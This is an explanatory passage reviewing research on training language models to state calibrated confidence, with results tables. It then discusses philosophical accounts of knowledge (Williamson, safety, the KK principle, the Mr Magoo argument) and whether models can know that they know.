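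The second row shows the results of a model that says it is 100% confident every time. It was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, with an ECE of 0.37, and on 46% of the questions in the other sets, with an ECE of 0.46. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but this holds only for the unfamiliar sets. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model learned to answer more questions correctly.

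On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but much of that improvement was possible without distinguishing between answers, since a model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.235. The rest came from telling better answers from worse ones, which RLCR did only moderately well. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the second model that rated finished answers was better at this, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

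The written analysis of possible errors improved calibration less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of only 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

On the unfamiliar sets, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors on such sets are often high. They also found that a model might give high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. If it gives "Canberra, 70%" in one session and "Sydney, 60%" in another, the two add up to more than 100%, so at least one is too high. The sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

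### Training all the numbers at once

RLCR draws one confidence per response and scores it. *ConfTuner* instead scores the probabilities of all the numbers from 0 to 100. If πᵢ is the probability of the number *i*, the loss for an answer is the average Brier penalty over the possible draws:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

In the earlier example, a model gave "90" a probability of 0.5, "95" 0.3 and "80" 0.2. The model's loss is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.014 if its answer is right, and 0.80 if it is wrong.

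*ConfTuner* includes a theorem that this loss is proper for stated numbers, which follows from the Brier derivation. Each number *i* contributes an expected penalty of (*i*/100 − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), weighted by the probability the model gives that number. The average is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to *q*. A perfectly trained model would therefore state "67" on every draw for an answer with a two-in-three chance of being correct. Because the loss concerns only the number that follows an existing answer, it doesn't encourage deliberate errors and needs no extra point for correctness.

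The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on four question sets the models hadn't trained on. The averages over those four sets are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | ECE on the other sets | AUROC on the other sets |
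|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |

Qwen remained very overconfident even on new questions from the dataset it had trained on. The theorem describes the number that minimises the loss, but training may stop far from it. Some datasets also showed no improvement even though the averages improved. For example, Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at 0.51.

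Some of the improvement from training only on percentages carried over to sorting answers into high, medium and low confidence, which all three models did better on average. The researchers also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.16. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without special access to the system that produced them.

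### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tests whether training a model to express confidence in one way also improves how it expresses confidence in another. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. In the other, it had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and then answer both.

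The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on examples built from the models' own answers. For each question, they sampled several answers from the model and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. For the comparison task, the model had to pick the question whose answers agreed more. The training questions came from expert-level multiple choice, school mathematics and trivia.

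On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini became much better at stating its confidence. Its ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The initial error was so large because the model got most of these problems wrong while usually stating 85% to 95% confidence, so just stating a lower number would have removed most of it. The rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy barely changed.

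The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini stated its confidence on three datasets it hadn't trained on, covering common misconceptions, medicine and law. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Test set | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.79 |
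| LegalBench | 0.33 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.15 / 0.66 |

Training to rate answers mostly carried over to the new subjects. The exception was calibration on TruthfulQA. The model had been fairly well calibrated there, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18, though the change wasn't statistically significant. Training on either task alone, rating answers or comparing questions, did little for the other. Training on both gave the best AUROC on all three sets. It also improved Llama's ratings, but not its comparisons.

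Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and comparing as separate routines, not as two uses of one internal signal. The results fit that view, but they could also arise if both tasks used the same signal and training changed only how the model turns it into a number or a choice. Practice at one needn't help with the other. Either way, a user can't assume that a model trained to state accurate percentages will be equally good at deciding which of its tasks to hand over to someone else.

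### Training data without doubt

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a failure with a simple cause. The study also used repeated answers to set the target confidence, but with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B and only trivia questions. The target ranged in steps from 5%, if none of ten answers to a question was right, to 95%, if all ten were. The plan, registered before the experiment, was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat errors.

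After this training, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the study should stop there. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Almost all the remaining examples had high targets, so the model could imitate them well by stating 95% confidence on every question.

In a follow-up that was not part of the registered plan, the study trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same answers with the confidences shuffled stayed at chance. But the trained model almost always stated one of two confidences: 95% for about half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for nearly all the rest, of which 22% were right. A reader could use these confidences to decide which answers to check, but the first is about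 18 points too high and the second about 17 points too low. The model probably settled on two values because it had got either all ten answers right or none for 85% of the questions.

Accuracy also fell by about 7.5 points in the filtered version, which left out wrong answers, so training on wrong answers can't be the whole explanation for the drop. The improvement needs replication because it comes from one model and one training run.

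### Numbers the model never tries

A similar shortage can arise in reinforcement learning, because a model learns only from the responses it generates. If it never states 30% confidence, training can't reward it for doing so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports on three small reasoning models that each generated ten responses per mathematics question. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

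They make this precise with a formula for how strongly training changes each number. Let πᵢ again be the probability that the model states number *i*, ηᵢ the raw score in the network from which that probability comes, and *u*ᵢ the expected reward for stating it. The average expected reward *J* then changes with each raw score by

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A number with a probability near zero hardly changes, however good it would be. A number with a probability near one also hardly changes, because it makes up nearly all of the average *J*, so its *u*ᵢ is almost equal to *J*. If the model states 95% in 99 of 100 cases, the changes to all the numbers add up to at most 0.02, even when 95% is far too high.

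Although *ConfTuner*'s loss includes all 101 numbers without sampling them, the same formula applies because the expected loss is this average reward with the sign reversed. That might help explain why Qwen remained so overconfident, but neither paper tested it.

Wang and colleagues observed the problem in Qwen3-8B after RLCR training on mathematics. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that calibration error fell during training while AUROC did not improve. In their final results, however, the AUROC over eight mathematics tests was 0.82 after RLCR and 0.72 for the untrained model, so RLCR did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

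Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of imitation before reinforcement learning. They generate 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result. If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises the whole range of confidence. The model imitates the confidence in every example but the reasoning and answer only in the right ones. This would also have addressed the worry in the Gemma study, which filtered out the examples of doubt to avoid teaching errors.

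With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on the mathematics tests fell from 0.14 to 0.09. On eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension, it fell from 0.31 to 0.18. AUROC rose in both cases. Calibration error also fell with four other reinforcement learning methods. Outside mathematics, imitation alone improved calibration but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

### What the guarantee covers

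Training is mathematically guaranteed to make stated confidence match the share of right answers only if it reaches the lowest possible expected Brier loss and new questions come from the same source as the training questions. Qwen's results after *ConfTuner* training show that the first condition can fail badly. Even when both conditions hold, stated confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, as RLCR's did on HotpotQA.

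In this training, an answer counts as right if the grading program accepts it. Damani and colleagues accepted a HotpotQA answer only if it matched the key exactly, so the model learned to predict whether its answer would match exactly. Strict matching rejected many acceptable answers in Kim and Kang's tests. Confidence trained this way may therefore be too low for a reader who would accept "USA" when the key says "United States".

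The proof guarantees nothing about questions unlike those in training, because the training loss doesn't depend on the confidence the model states on them. Two models with perfect training scores could state 90% and 40% on the same unfamiliar question. In the earlier example of obscure provincial capitals, stating 90% when only 40% of the answers are right adds (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25 to the expected Brier score, and training would not have corrected this error.

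The experiments give some reason to expect improvement on unfamiliar questions, but not to rely on a particular figure. The remaining error was usually larger than on familiar questions. An exception was Qwen3-8B, which Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR. Its error was 0.23 on HotpotQA, the familiar set, and 0.17 on the others. A user needs graded answers to their own kind of question to find out how reliable the model's confidence is there. With a random sample of 250 answers for which the model stated 80% confidence, the share that are right will usually be within about five points of the true rate for all such answers.

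## Does a model that answers reliably know, and know that it knows?

Grading enough of a model's answers shows how often they are right, but not whether the model knows any of them. Judging a model's claim to know something takes some idea of what knowledge requires besides truth. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases that refute the long-standard proposal that knowledge is true belief with a good justification, and others have added more. In one of these cases, someone sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. The belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so few people would call it knowledge.

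### Knowledge first

Philosophers spent decades trying to repair the definition, and each repair ran into new counterexamples. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson proposed that they stop looking for a definition. He agrees that anyone who knows something believes it and is right, but denies that knowledge is just true belief plus some further condition. He treats knowledge as the basic notion and uses it to explain belief, so that believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it. Philosophers call this approach knowledge-first epistemology.

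One of his reasons is that knowledge often explains behaviour better than true belief does. A burglar ransacks a house all night, at great risk, because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had believed this only because someone had falsely told him that the diamond was under the bed, his belief would still have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking there. Similarly, two models may both answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, one because many of its training texts call Canberra the capital, and the other because it takes Canberra to be Australia's largest city. The second is likely to switch to "Sydney" if a user mentions the population figures.

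None of this makes it easier for a model to know something. If knowing entails believing, and models have no beliefs, then every "I know it" from a model is false, however reliable its answers are. Keeling and Street consider it unsettled whether models have credences, and the same doubt applies to beliefs. Asking what a model knows is only interesting if models have beliefs, or something close enough.

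Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. Suppose a model knows that Canberra is Australia's capital. That fact is then part of its evidence, so the probability that "Canberra" is right, given its evidence, is 1. Suppose the model is wrong about the capital of some province, but is in the same kind of internal state as if it knew. Its false answer isn't part of its evidence, because nobody can know a falsehood. The model therefore has weaker evidence in the second case, though there may be nothing in the network that marks the difference. So a model could be mistaken about how strongly its evidence supports an answer, even if its stated confidence is well calibrated.

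His rule that one should assert only what one knows bears most directly on what a model writes. A model that answers "Canberra" without qualification breaks this rule if it is guessing, even though the answer is true. "Probably Canberra" may still be fine, since the model might know that Canberra is likely. The rule also applies to "I know it", so a model should write that only if it knows that it knows. If one can know something without being able to know that one knows it, a model could be right to answer "Canberra" but wrong to add "and I know it".

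### The lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery has sold a million tickets and the organisers have drawn one winner but haven't announced it. Ann believes her ticket lost, and the probability that she is right is 99.9999%. Most people would still say she doesn't know it lost. If a friend told her flatly "your ticket lost", she could fairly object that the friend doesn't know that. A bigger lottery would make no difference. But if she reads in a newspaper that ticket 417,203 won, she can know that this ticket won, although newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in a million.

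A true belief therefore does not become knowledge by being probable enough. Williamson (2009) works with what he calls a "non-probabilistic conception of knowledge". A program that printed "this ticket lost, 99.9999%" for each of the million tickets would be perfectly calibrated and almost perfectly accurate, but it would not know any of its answers.

A language model can answer reliably without knowing about the particular case. Asked whether a person with an unfamiliar name has won a Nobel Prize, a model may answer "no" only because hardly anyone has. It would be right nearly every time, but it would say the same about an obscure laureate. Excellent scores on a test with many such questions would not show that the model knows anything about the people in them. This doesn't matter to users who only want the odds, but it does matter to someone who asks because they suspect an exception, such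 as a patient with common symptoms and a rare disease.

### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

One explanation of Ann's ignorance is that her belief isn't safe. A slightly different draw would have made her ticket the winner, and she would still have believed that it had lost. The newspaper reader would be wrong only if something had gone wrong at the paper, which is arguably a bigger departure from what happened.

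Safety needs a more careful definition than "could not easily have been false", because only errors made in the same way, or on the same "basis", count against a belief. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, imagine someone who hears a reliable doorbell and concludes that someone is at the door. She knows this even if someone might easily have told her, falsely, that there was a visitor, because she would then have formed the belief in a different way.

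The definition of safety needs another refinement for arithmetic. Since 17 × 23 must equal 391, even a wild guess of 391 could not have been false. To exclude such guesses, the definition has to require that the same method could not easily have led to a false belief about something similar, such as 17 × 24.

There are several ways a language model's correct answer could easily have been wrong. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Canberra" in six sessions out of ten and "Sydney" in the other four, so a user who sees "Canberra" could easily have seen "Sydney". The answer may also depend on the wording of the question. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Even a model that answers a question correctly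 every time, in any wording, may get similar questions wrong. If it also answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of New South Wales, its success with Australia looks like luck.

Researchers can test for all of this by repeating questions, rewording them and asking related ones. Overall accuracy can't replace such tests, because two models that are each right 95% of the time may differ greatly in how many of their right answers are safe.

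Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* retells a case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. I pour myself some water and drink it next to a woman who has just won the lottery. Had she lost, as she very nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in my glass. It seems that I know I am drinking pure water, although I could easily have been wrong. Similarly, a model might learn a fact from an encyclopedia article that a vandal was about to falsify when a company copied it for training. If I know that my water is pure, the model may also know that fact.

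### What philosophers and computer scientists think models know

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, what knowledge is and whether language models have it. Respondents rated short statements of five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

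| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| True belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that has no definition | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

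The third row is meant to represent Williamson's view, but the poor result is weak evidence about that view. Williamson thinks that only truths can be known. Fierro and colleagues describe his view as relativist, and their version for models counts a statement as known if it is in the model's "knowledge bank", whether or not it is true.

When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey included roughly 50 philosophers and 40 computer scientists, so replacing a few respondents would have changed these figures noticeably, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two groups' different preferred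 definitions of knowledge rather than from different views of what models can do.

Fierro and colleagues show how much depends on the definition by asking a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The full true-belief definition requires a belief to fit with everything else the believer accepts, so by that definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the justification definition it does, because it gave a good explanation when asked to reason step by step. It also knows by the prediction definition, since "mammals don't lay eggs" leads to correct predictions about nearly all mammals.

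The consistency test seems too strict. Plenty of people who know that a platypus is a mammal would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions. The justification test may be too easy, because a model can write a good explanation unrelated to why it gave the answer. The popular definition based on intellectual virtue comes closest to what a user wants to find out. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing it by looking inside the network for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing. This would directly address the worry about lucky answers, but they regard it as an open problem.

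### Does knowing bring knowing that one knows?

Suppose a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Whether it can also know that it knows this depends partly on whether the KK principle is true. The principle says that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. Jaakko Hintikka, a founder of the logic of knowledge, defended a version of it in 1962. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued roughly that knowing something in a strong sense requires evidence so good that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing it. If the evidence left open that one doesn't know, further inquiry might reveal this and so give one a reason to stop believing. Evidence this good must therefore also show that one knows.

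Hintikka later stressed that his argument applied only to this strong kind of knowledge, which may be very different from what people ordinarily mean by "knowledge". By that standard, both models and people would know almost nothing.

Reliabilist theories hold, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. These theories make it easier for a model to know things but harder for it to know that it knows them. Finding out whether a process is reliable takes investigation, and a reliable model may have no information about its own reliability. It could then know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and have no way of finding out that it knows this.

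KK nevertheless has some intuitive support. Someone who says "Canberra is the capital, but I take no position on whether I know that" sounds incoherent. If people should assert only what they know, KK can also explain why "Canberra is the capital, but I don't know that I know it" sounds wrong. Anyone who knew the first half would know that they knew it, which would make the second half false, so nobody could know the whole sentence. Philosophers have also used KK to explain how people coordinate. Two generals on opposite hills may attack only if each knows that the other will attack, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If knowing something once is enough for all the higher levels, the generals can meet this condition.

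### Mr Magoo and the tree

Williamson's best-known argument against KK is about a man, Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it isn't 3 inches tall, but he can't judge heights to the inch, and he knows this about himself. The argument uses four premises besides the fact that nobody can know a falsehood:

- Magoo knows that the tree isn't 3 inches tall.
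- For every number *i*, Magoo knows this: if he knows that the tree isn't *i* inches tall, then it isn't *i* + 1 inches tall either. (If it were *i* + 1 inches tall, his eyes couldn't rule out *i*.)
- Magoo knows whatever follows from things he knows. This is a form of closure.
- If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it. This is KK.

By KK, Magoo knows that he knows the tree isn't 3 inches tall. He also knows that if he knows this, the tree isn't 4 inches tall. By closure, he knows that it isn't 4 inches tall. The same reasoning takes him from 4 to 5, and after 663 rounds he knows that the tree isn't 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, so at least one premise must be false. Williamson thinks KK is the least plausible of the premises.

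Defenders of KK have rejected each of the argument's other assumptions. Anyone who denies closure can stop the argument at the first round. A sceptic can deny that Magoo knows even that the tree isn't 3 inches tall, but that is hard to accept. In *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, Sharon and Spectre (2008) reject the second premise, that his knowledge always leaves a margin of an inch.

They point out that this premise can't hold for every way of knowing a height. If Magoo measured a tree and found that it was 101 inches tall, he would know that it wasn't 100 inches tall, even though it was 101. The premise is plausible only for what he knows just by looking. He knows by looking that the tree isn't 3 inches tall, and can infer that it isn't 4. But he reached "not 4" partly by inference, so the premise doesn't apply to it, and the argument stops after one step.

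Williamson's supporters could extend the premise to whatever Magoo knows by looking or by reflecting on what he sees. Sharon and Spectre call this ad hoc, because the reason for the margin was Magoo's poor eyesight, which doesn't affect his inferences. They add that someone who finds KK plausible can treat the contradiction as a reason to reject the extended premise rather than KK.

This reply has some force, but the other side can answer it by appealing to safety. Take the largest height below 666 inches that Magoo can rule out by looking, say 600 inches. From his knowledge that he knows the tree isn't 600 inches tall, he infers that it isn't 601. If it had been 601 inches tall, he might still have judged by looking that it wasn't 600, thought he knew this, and falsely concluded that it wasn't 601. His conclusion could therefore easily have been false, unless reasoning from knowledge and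 reasoning from a mistaken claim to knowledge count as different ways of forming a belief.

Williamson has a related argument about anything that comes or goes gradually. Suppose someone feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but doesn't notice any change from one millisecond to the next. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold a millisecond later, since otherwise their belief was too close to being false to count as knowledge. If they always knew when they felt cold, then feeling cold at any moment would guarantee feeling cold at the next, and they would still feel cold at noon. So at some point they must feel cold without being in a position to know it.

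Knowledge can also come gradually. A model in training presumably doesn't learn in one step that Canberra is Australia's capital, so there may be a stage at which it knows this but can't yet know that it does. Some philosophers reply that feeling cold is the same as believing that one feels cold, which would make the belief safe. But they concede that this doesn't support KK, because people often believe they know something when they don't.

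### A model that is right often enough but can't tell

The same problem could affect a model that estimates its own reliability. Suppose, as an invented example, that knowing an answer requires at least 95% accuracy on close variants of the question, such as rewordings and questions about similar facts. A model is 96% accurate on the variants of one question, so when it answers that question correctly, it knows the answer. Its estimate of this accuracy can be off by up to 3 percentage points in either direction.

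If the model's true accuracy is 96% and its estimate is exactly right, it can conclude only that its accuracy is between 93% and 99%. Part of that range is below 95%, so the model can't conclude that it knows. It would need an estimate of 98% or more to conclude that, which would be at least two points too high. Even a model with perfect accuracy might get an estimate of 97% and be unable to conclude that it knows.

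If a user grades the model's answers to a random sample of about 1,500 variants, the share of right answers will usually be within one percentage point of the true 96%. The user can then be fairly confident that the model meets the requirement, even though the model can't be.

A fixed accuracy threshold only approximates safety. If the 4% of variants the model gets wrong are all very close to the original question, its answer to that question could easily have been wrong, and a strict defender of safety would deny that the model knew the answer.

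### Can a claim to know rest on the knowledge itself?

In that example, the model learns about its own knowledge by estimating how often it is right. Das and Salow agree that it would be surprising if people could always find out what they know by observing their own behaviour or through some kind of inner perception. But they think people can use another method, the transparency method, and that it supports a version of KK even if knowledge requires reliability.

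They start from a rule of Alex Byrne's, similar to his rule for belief: "If *p*, believe that you know that *p*." A person *follows* the rule if they know *p* and conclude from *p* that they know it. If they believe *p* without knowing it, they are only *trying* to follow the rule.

Anyone who follows this rule reaches a true conclusion, because following it requires knowing *p*. The rule resembles logical inference in this way. Someone who knows there is a sheep in the field and concludes there is a sheep or a cow can't be wrong. But someone who knows the doorbell rang and concludes there is a visitor may be wrong, because a faulty wire could have set it off. Das and Salow therefore hope that KK will hold wherever a suitable closure principle does.

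The Mr Magoo example is a problem for the view that anyone who knows something can also know that they know it. In this version, Mr Magoo could easily make the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter, so when he looks at a 100-inch tree, the most he can know is that it is at least 95 inches tall. Suppose he concludes that he knows this. He could easily have been looking at a 98-inch tree and made the same judgement. It would have been true, but not knowledge, because at 98 inches the most he can know is that the tree is at least 93 inches tall. His claim to know would then have been false, so his actual claim to know, though true, appears to be unsafe.

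Whether it really is unsafe depends on whether Magoo would have formed his belief in the same way in both cases. Das and Salow consider three descriptions of how he formed it:

- *He inferred it from something he believed.* The 98-inch case then counts against him. But so would similar cases against ordinary logic. Suppose a woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep had nearly escaped, and if it had, someone would have kept her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep. She would have made the same inference from a false belief. On this description, her actual conclusion is unsafe, yet she surely knows it.
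- *He inferred it from something he believed by sight.* This solves the sheep problem, because the woman's false belief would have come from testimony. Magoo's claim would still be unsafe. Das and Salow reject the description because the way a belief was formed should help to explain why it is true. The woman's conclusion would have been just as true if she had known about the sheep in some other way, so they consider sight an irrelevant detail. They compare it to citing the exact spot from which someone released a ball to explain why it rolled to the bottom of a basin.
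- *He inferred it from something he knew.* This is the description they accept. The 98-inch case no longer counts, since Magoo wouldn't have known what he inferred from. A claim to know that someone forms in this way can't be false, so it is always safe.

The argument against the second description is the least convincing part. "Her conclusion is true because she inferred it from something she knew" explains rather little, since only truths can be known. The fact that she saw the sheep and has good eyesight arguably explains more.

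Das and Salow also assume that we should describe inferences about ourselves the same way as logical inferences. Barnett's objection, that *p* is often weak evidence that we believe *p*, is a possible reason to treat them differently. Das and Salow reply that if we do, we have no good way to tell which description is right for claims about ourselves, so safety no longer counts for or against KK. They concede that their argument shows only that such claims are safe, not yet that they are knowledge.

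### Could a model meet these conditions?

The version of KK that Das and Salow defend covers only those who can apply the rule. They must have the concept of knowledge, which presumably excludes infants and most animals. They must be able to reason with what they know, unlike someone who can dial a friend's number but can't say what it is. They must also keep their knowledge when they consider whether they have it. Someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may start to doubt it when asked whether they know it.

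Current models use the word "know" competently, which is at least some evidence that they have the concept. It is less certain that they meet the second condition. A model that answers Berlin to one wording of a question and Hamburg to another has something like the dialler's knowledge, which can be used only with the right cue. Gemma did well on the third condition in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, seldom rejecting a right answer when the researchers asked about it.

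To follow Byrne's rule, a model must also reach "I know it" from its answer. A program that adds that sentence to every answer isn't following the rule, and neither is a model that has only learned to sound confident. If a model's claim to know depended on something like Gemma's stored confidence signal, it would come from assessing the answer, as the rule requires.

It is much harder to say whether the claim would rest on the model's knowledge or only on its belief. Gemma also accepted most of its wrong answers, and the network may process the answers it accepts in much the same way whether they are known, right by luck or wrong. Das and Salow would reply that the same is true of Magoo, whose thoughts may be the same in front of either tree. In their view, whether two people reason in the same way can depend on what they know, not only on what goes on inside them. If that is true of people,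 there seems to be no reason it would not also be true of models.

Even then, a reader couldn't use the model's claims to tell which answers it knew. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model knew 750 of its answers and wrote "I know it" after all 1,000. If each claim came from considering the question, Das and Salow would count the 750 true claims as safe, but the other 250 would be false and would look the same to a reader. A reader needs the model to have a reliable way of determining *whether* it knows. Das and Salow themselves note that someone can lack this and still have a reliable way of concluding that they know.

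Their argument also changes what the 96% example shows. If the model can base "I know it" directly on its knowledge, it doesn't need to estimate its accuracy, so the 3-point error doesn't matter. But the error does matter when the model has to tell the answers it knows from those it doesn't, for instance to decide when to warn the user.

### Wrong because people deny it?

In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against KK without relying on safety or margins. KK is the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. You 1-know something if you know it, 2-know it if you know that you 1-know it, and so on. Their character Doubting Dudley says that he knows he has hands but doesn't 100-know it. He says only what he believes, so he believes that he doesn't 100-know it. He also never believes what he knows to be false, so he doesn't know that he 100-knows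 it. But if KK were true and he knew that he has hands, he would know that he 100-knows it. So KK is false if Dudley knows that he has hands.

Denying KK isn't even necessary. Agnostic Agnes is unsure whether she 100-knows that she has hands, because she is unsure what knowledge requires. Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to love. Agnes wishes her friend Boris well but doesn't enjoy his company. She isn't sure whether love requires both, so she doesn't know whether she loves him.

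A language model could be in Dudley's position even without 100 levels. Suppose its developers train it to write "The capital is Canberra, but as a language model I don't really know anything." If it knows the capital and believes what it writes, it doesn't know that it knows the capital.

A defender of KK can answer that it requires only being *in a position* to know, which Dudley may be, since he could change his mind. Goldstein and Hawthorne say, roughly, that you are in a position to know something if you would know it were you to believe it with your current evidence and reliability. They then introduce Justified Justine, who has read brilliant papers against KK. Her evidence supports the view that she isn't in a position to 100-know that she has hands. If she suddenly came to believe, against her evidence, that she is in that position, she wouldn't know it.

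Justine's case concerns a slightly different principle, that whoever is in a position to know something is also in a position to know that they are in that position. Goldstein and Hawthorne challenge the version that Das and Salow defend by imagining that Dudley is 70% confident that he has hands, and that this is enough for belief and knowledge. Dudley wrongly thinks that belief takes 90% confidence, so he thinks he doesn't believe that he has hands. Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that he knows he has hands but isn't in a position to know that he knows.

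Models may resemble Justine more than most people do. Their training texts include a long dispute over whether language models can believe or know anything, and many of the philosophers surveyed by Fierro and colleagues thought they can't yet. A model that took this evidence seriously might be unable to know that it knows the capital of Australia, however secure its answer was. Das and Salow could reply that someone with such doubts can't apply Byrne's rule, so their restricted principle doesn't cover the case. That would protect the principle but leave open whether models with such doubts can know that they know.

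Other defenders of KK divide the mind into compartments, with KK holding in each. Dudley might deny in a philosophy seminar that he 100-knows anything, but know perfectly well outside it that he does. This defence may seem to suit models, since their claims about themselves can change with the prompt. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply with the case of a philosopher who, while arguing against KK, points to his hands as an example of something he doesn't 100-know. If KK holds in the seminar compartment, he can't know there that he has hands, even though he is pointing at them. A model raises the same difficulty if, in one reply, it gives the capital and denies knowing that it knows it.

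A related defence is that the standard for "know" rises during the conversation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who answers a question and is then asked "But do you know that?" generally has to check the answer against a higher standard. Goldstein and Hawthorne object that if KK holds at every standard, anyone who truthfully denies 100-knowing things has moved to a standard at which they know nothing. But the point about rising standards doesn't depend on KK. If a user keeps asking "But do you know that you know?" and the model eventually says no, the standard may have risen while the answer stayed just as reliable.

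## When does support for a premise pass to what follows from it?

A city can be a capital without anyone knowing it, so getting from "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to "I know that it is" takes a special principle such as KK. Other things a model may say about its answer follow from the answer itself. If Canberra is the capital, a model that answered "Canberra" was right, and its answer wasn't a made-up falsehood. It seems obvious that anyone who knows the answer and sees that these things follow knows them too, though some philosophers deny this. Others accept it but think the reasoning sometimes adds no support for the conclusion, because anyone in a position to start it must already have had independent support for that conclusion.

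### Closure and transmission

This principle, which seems obvious, is called closure. In Alspector-Kelly's version for a single premise, you know *Q* if you know *P* and believe *Q* because *P* implies it. He treats this as a claim about every possible case, so one possible exception would refute it.

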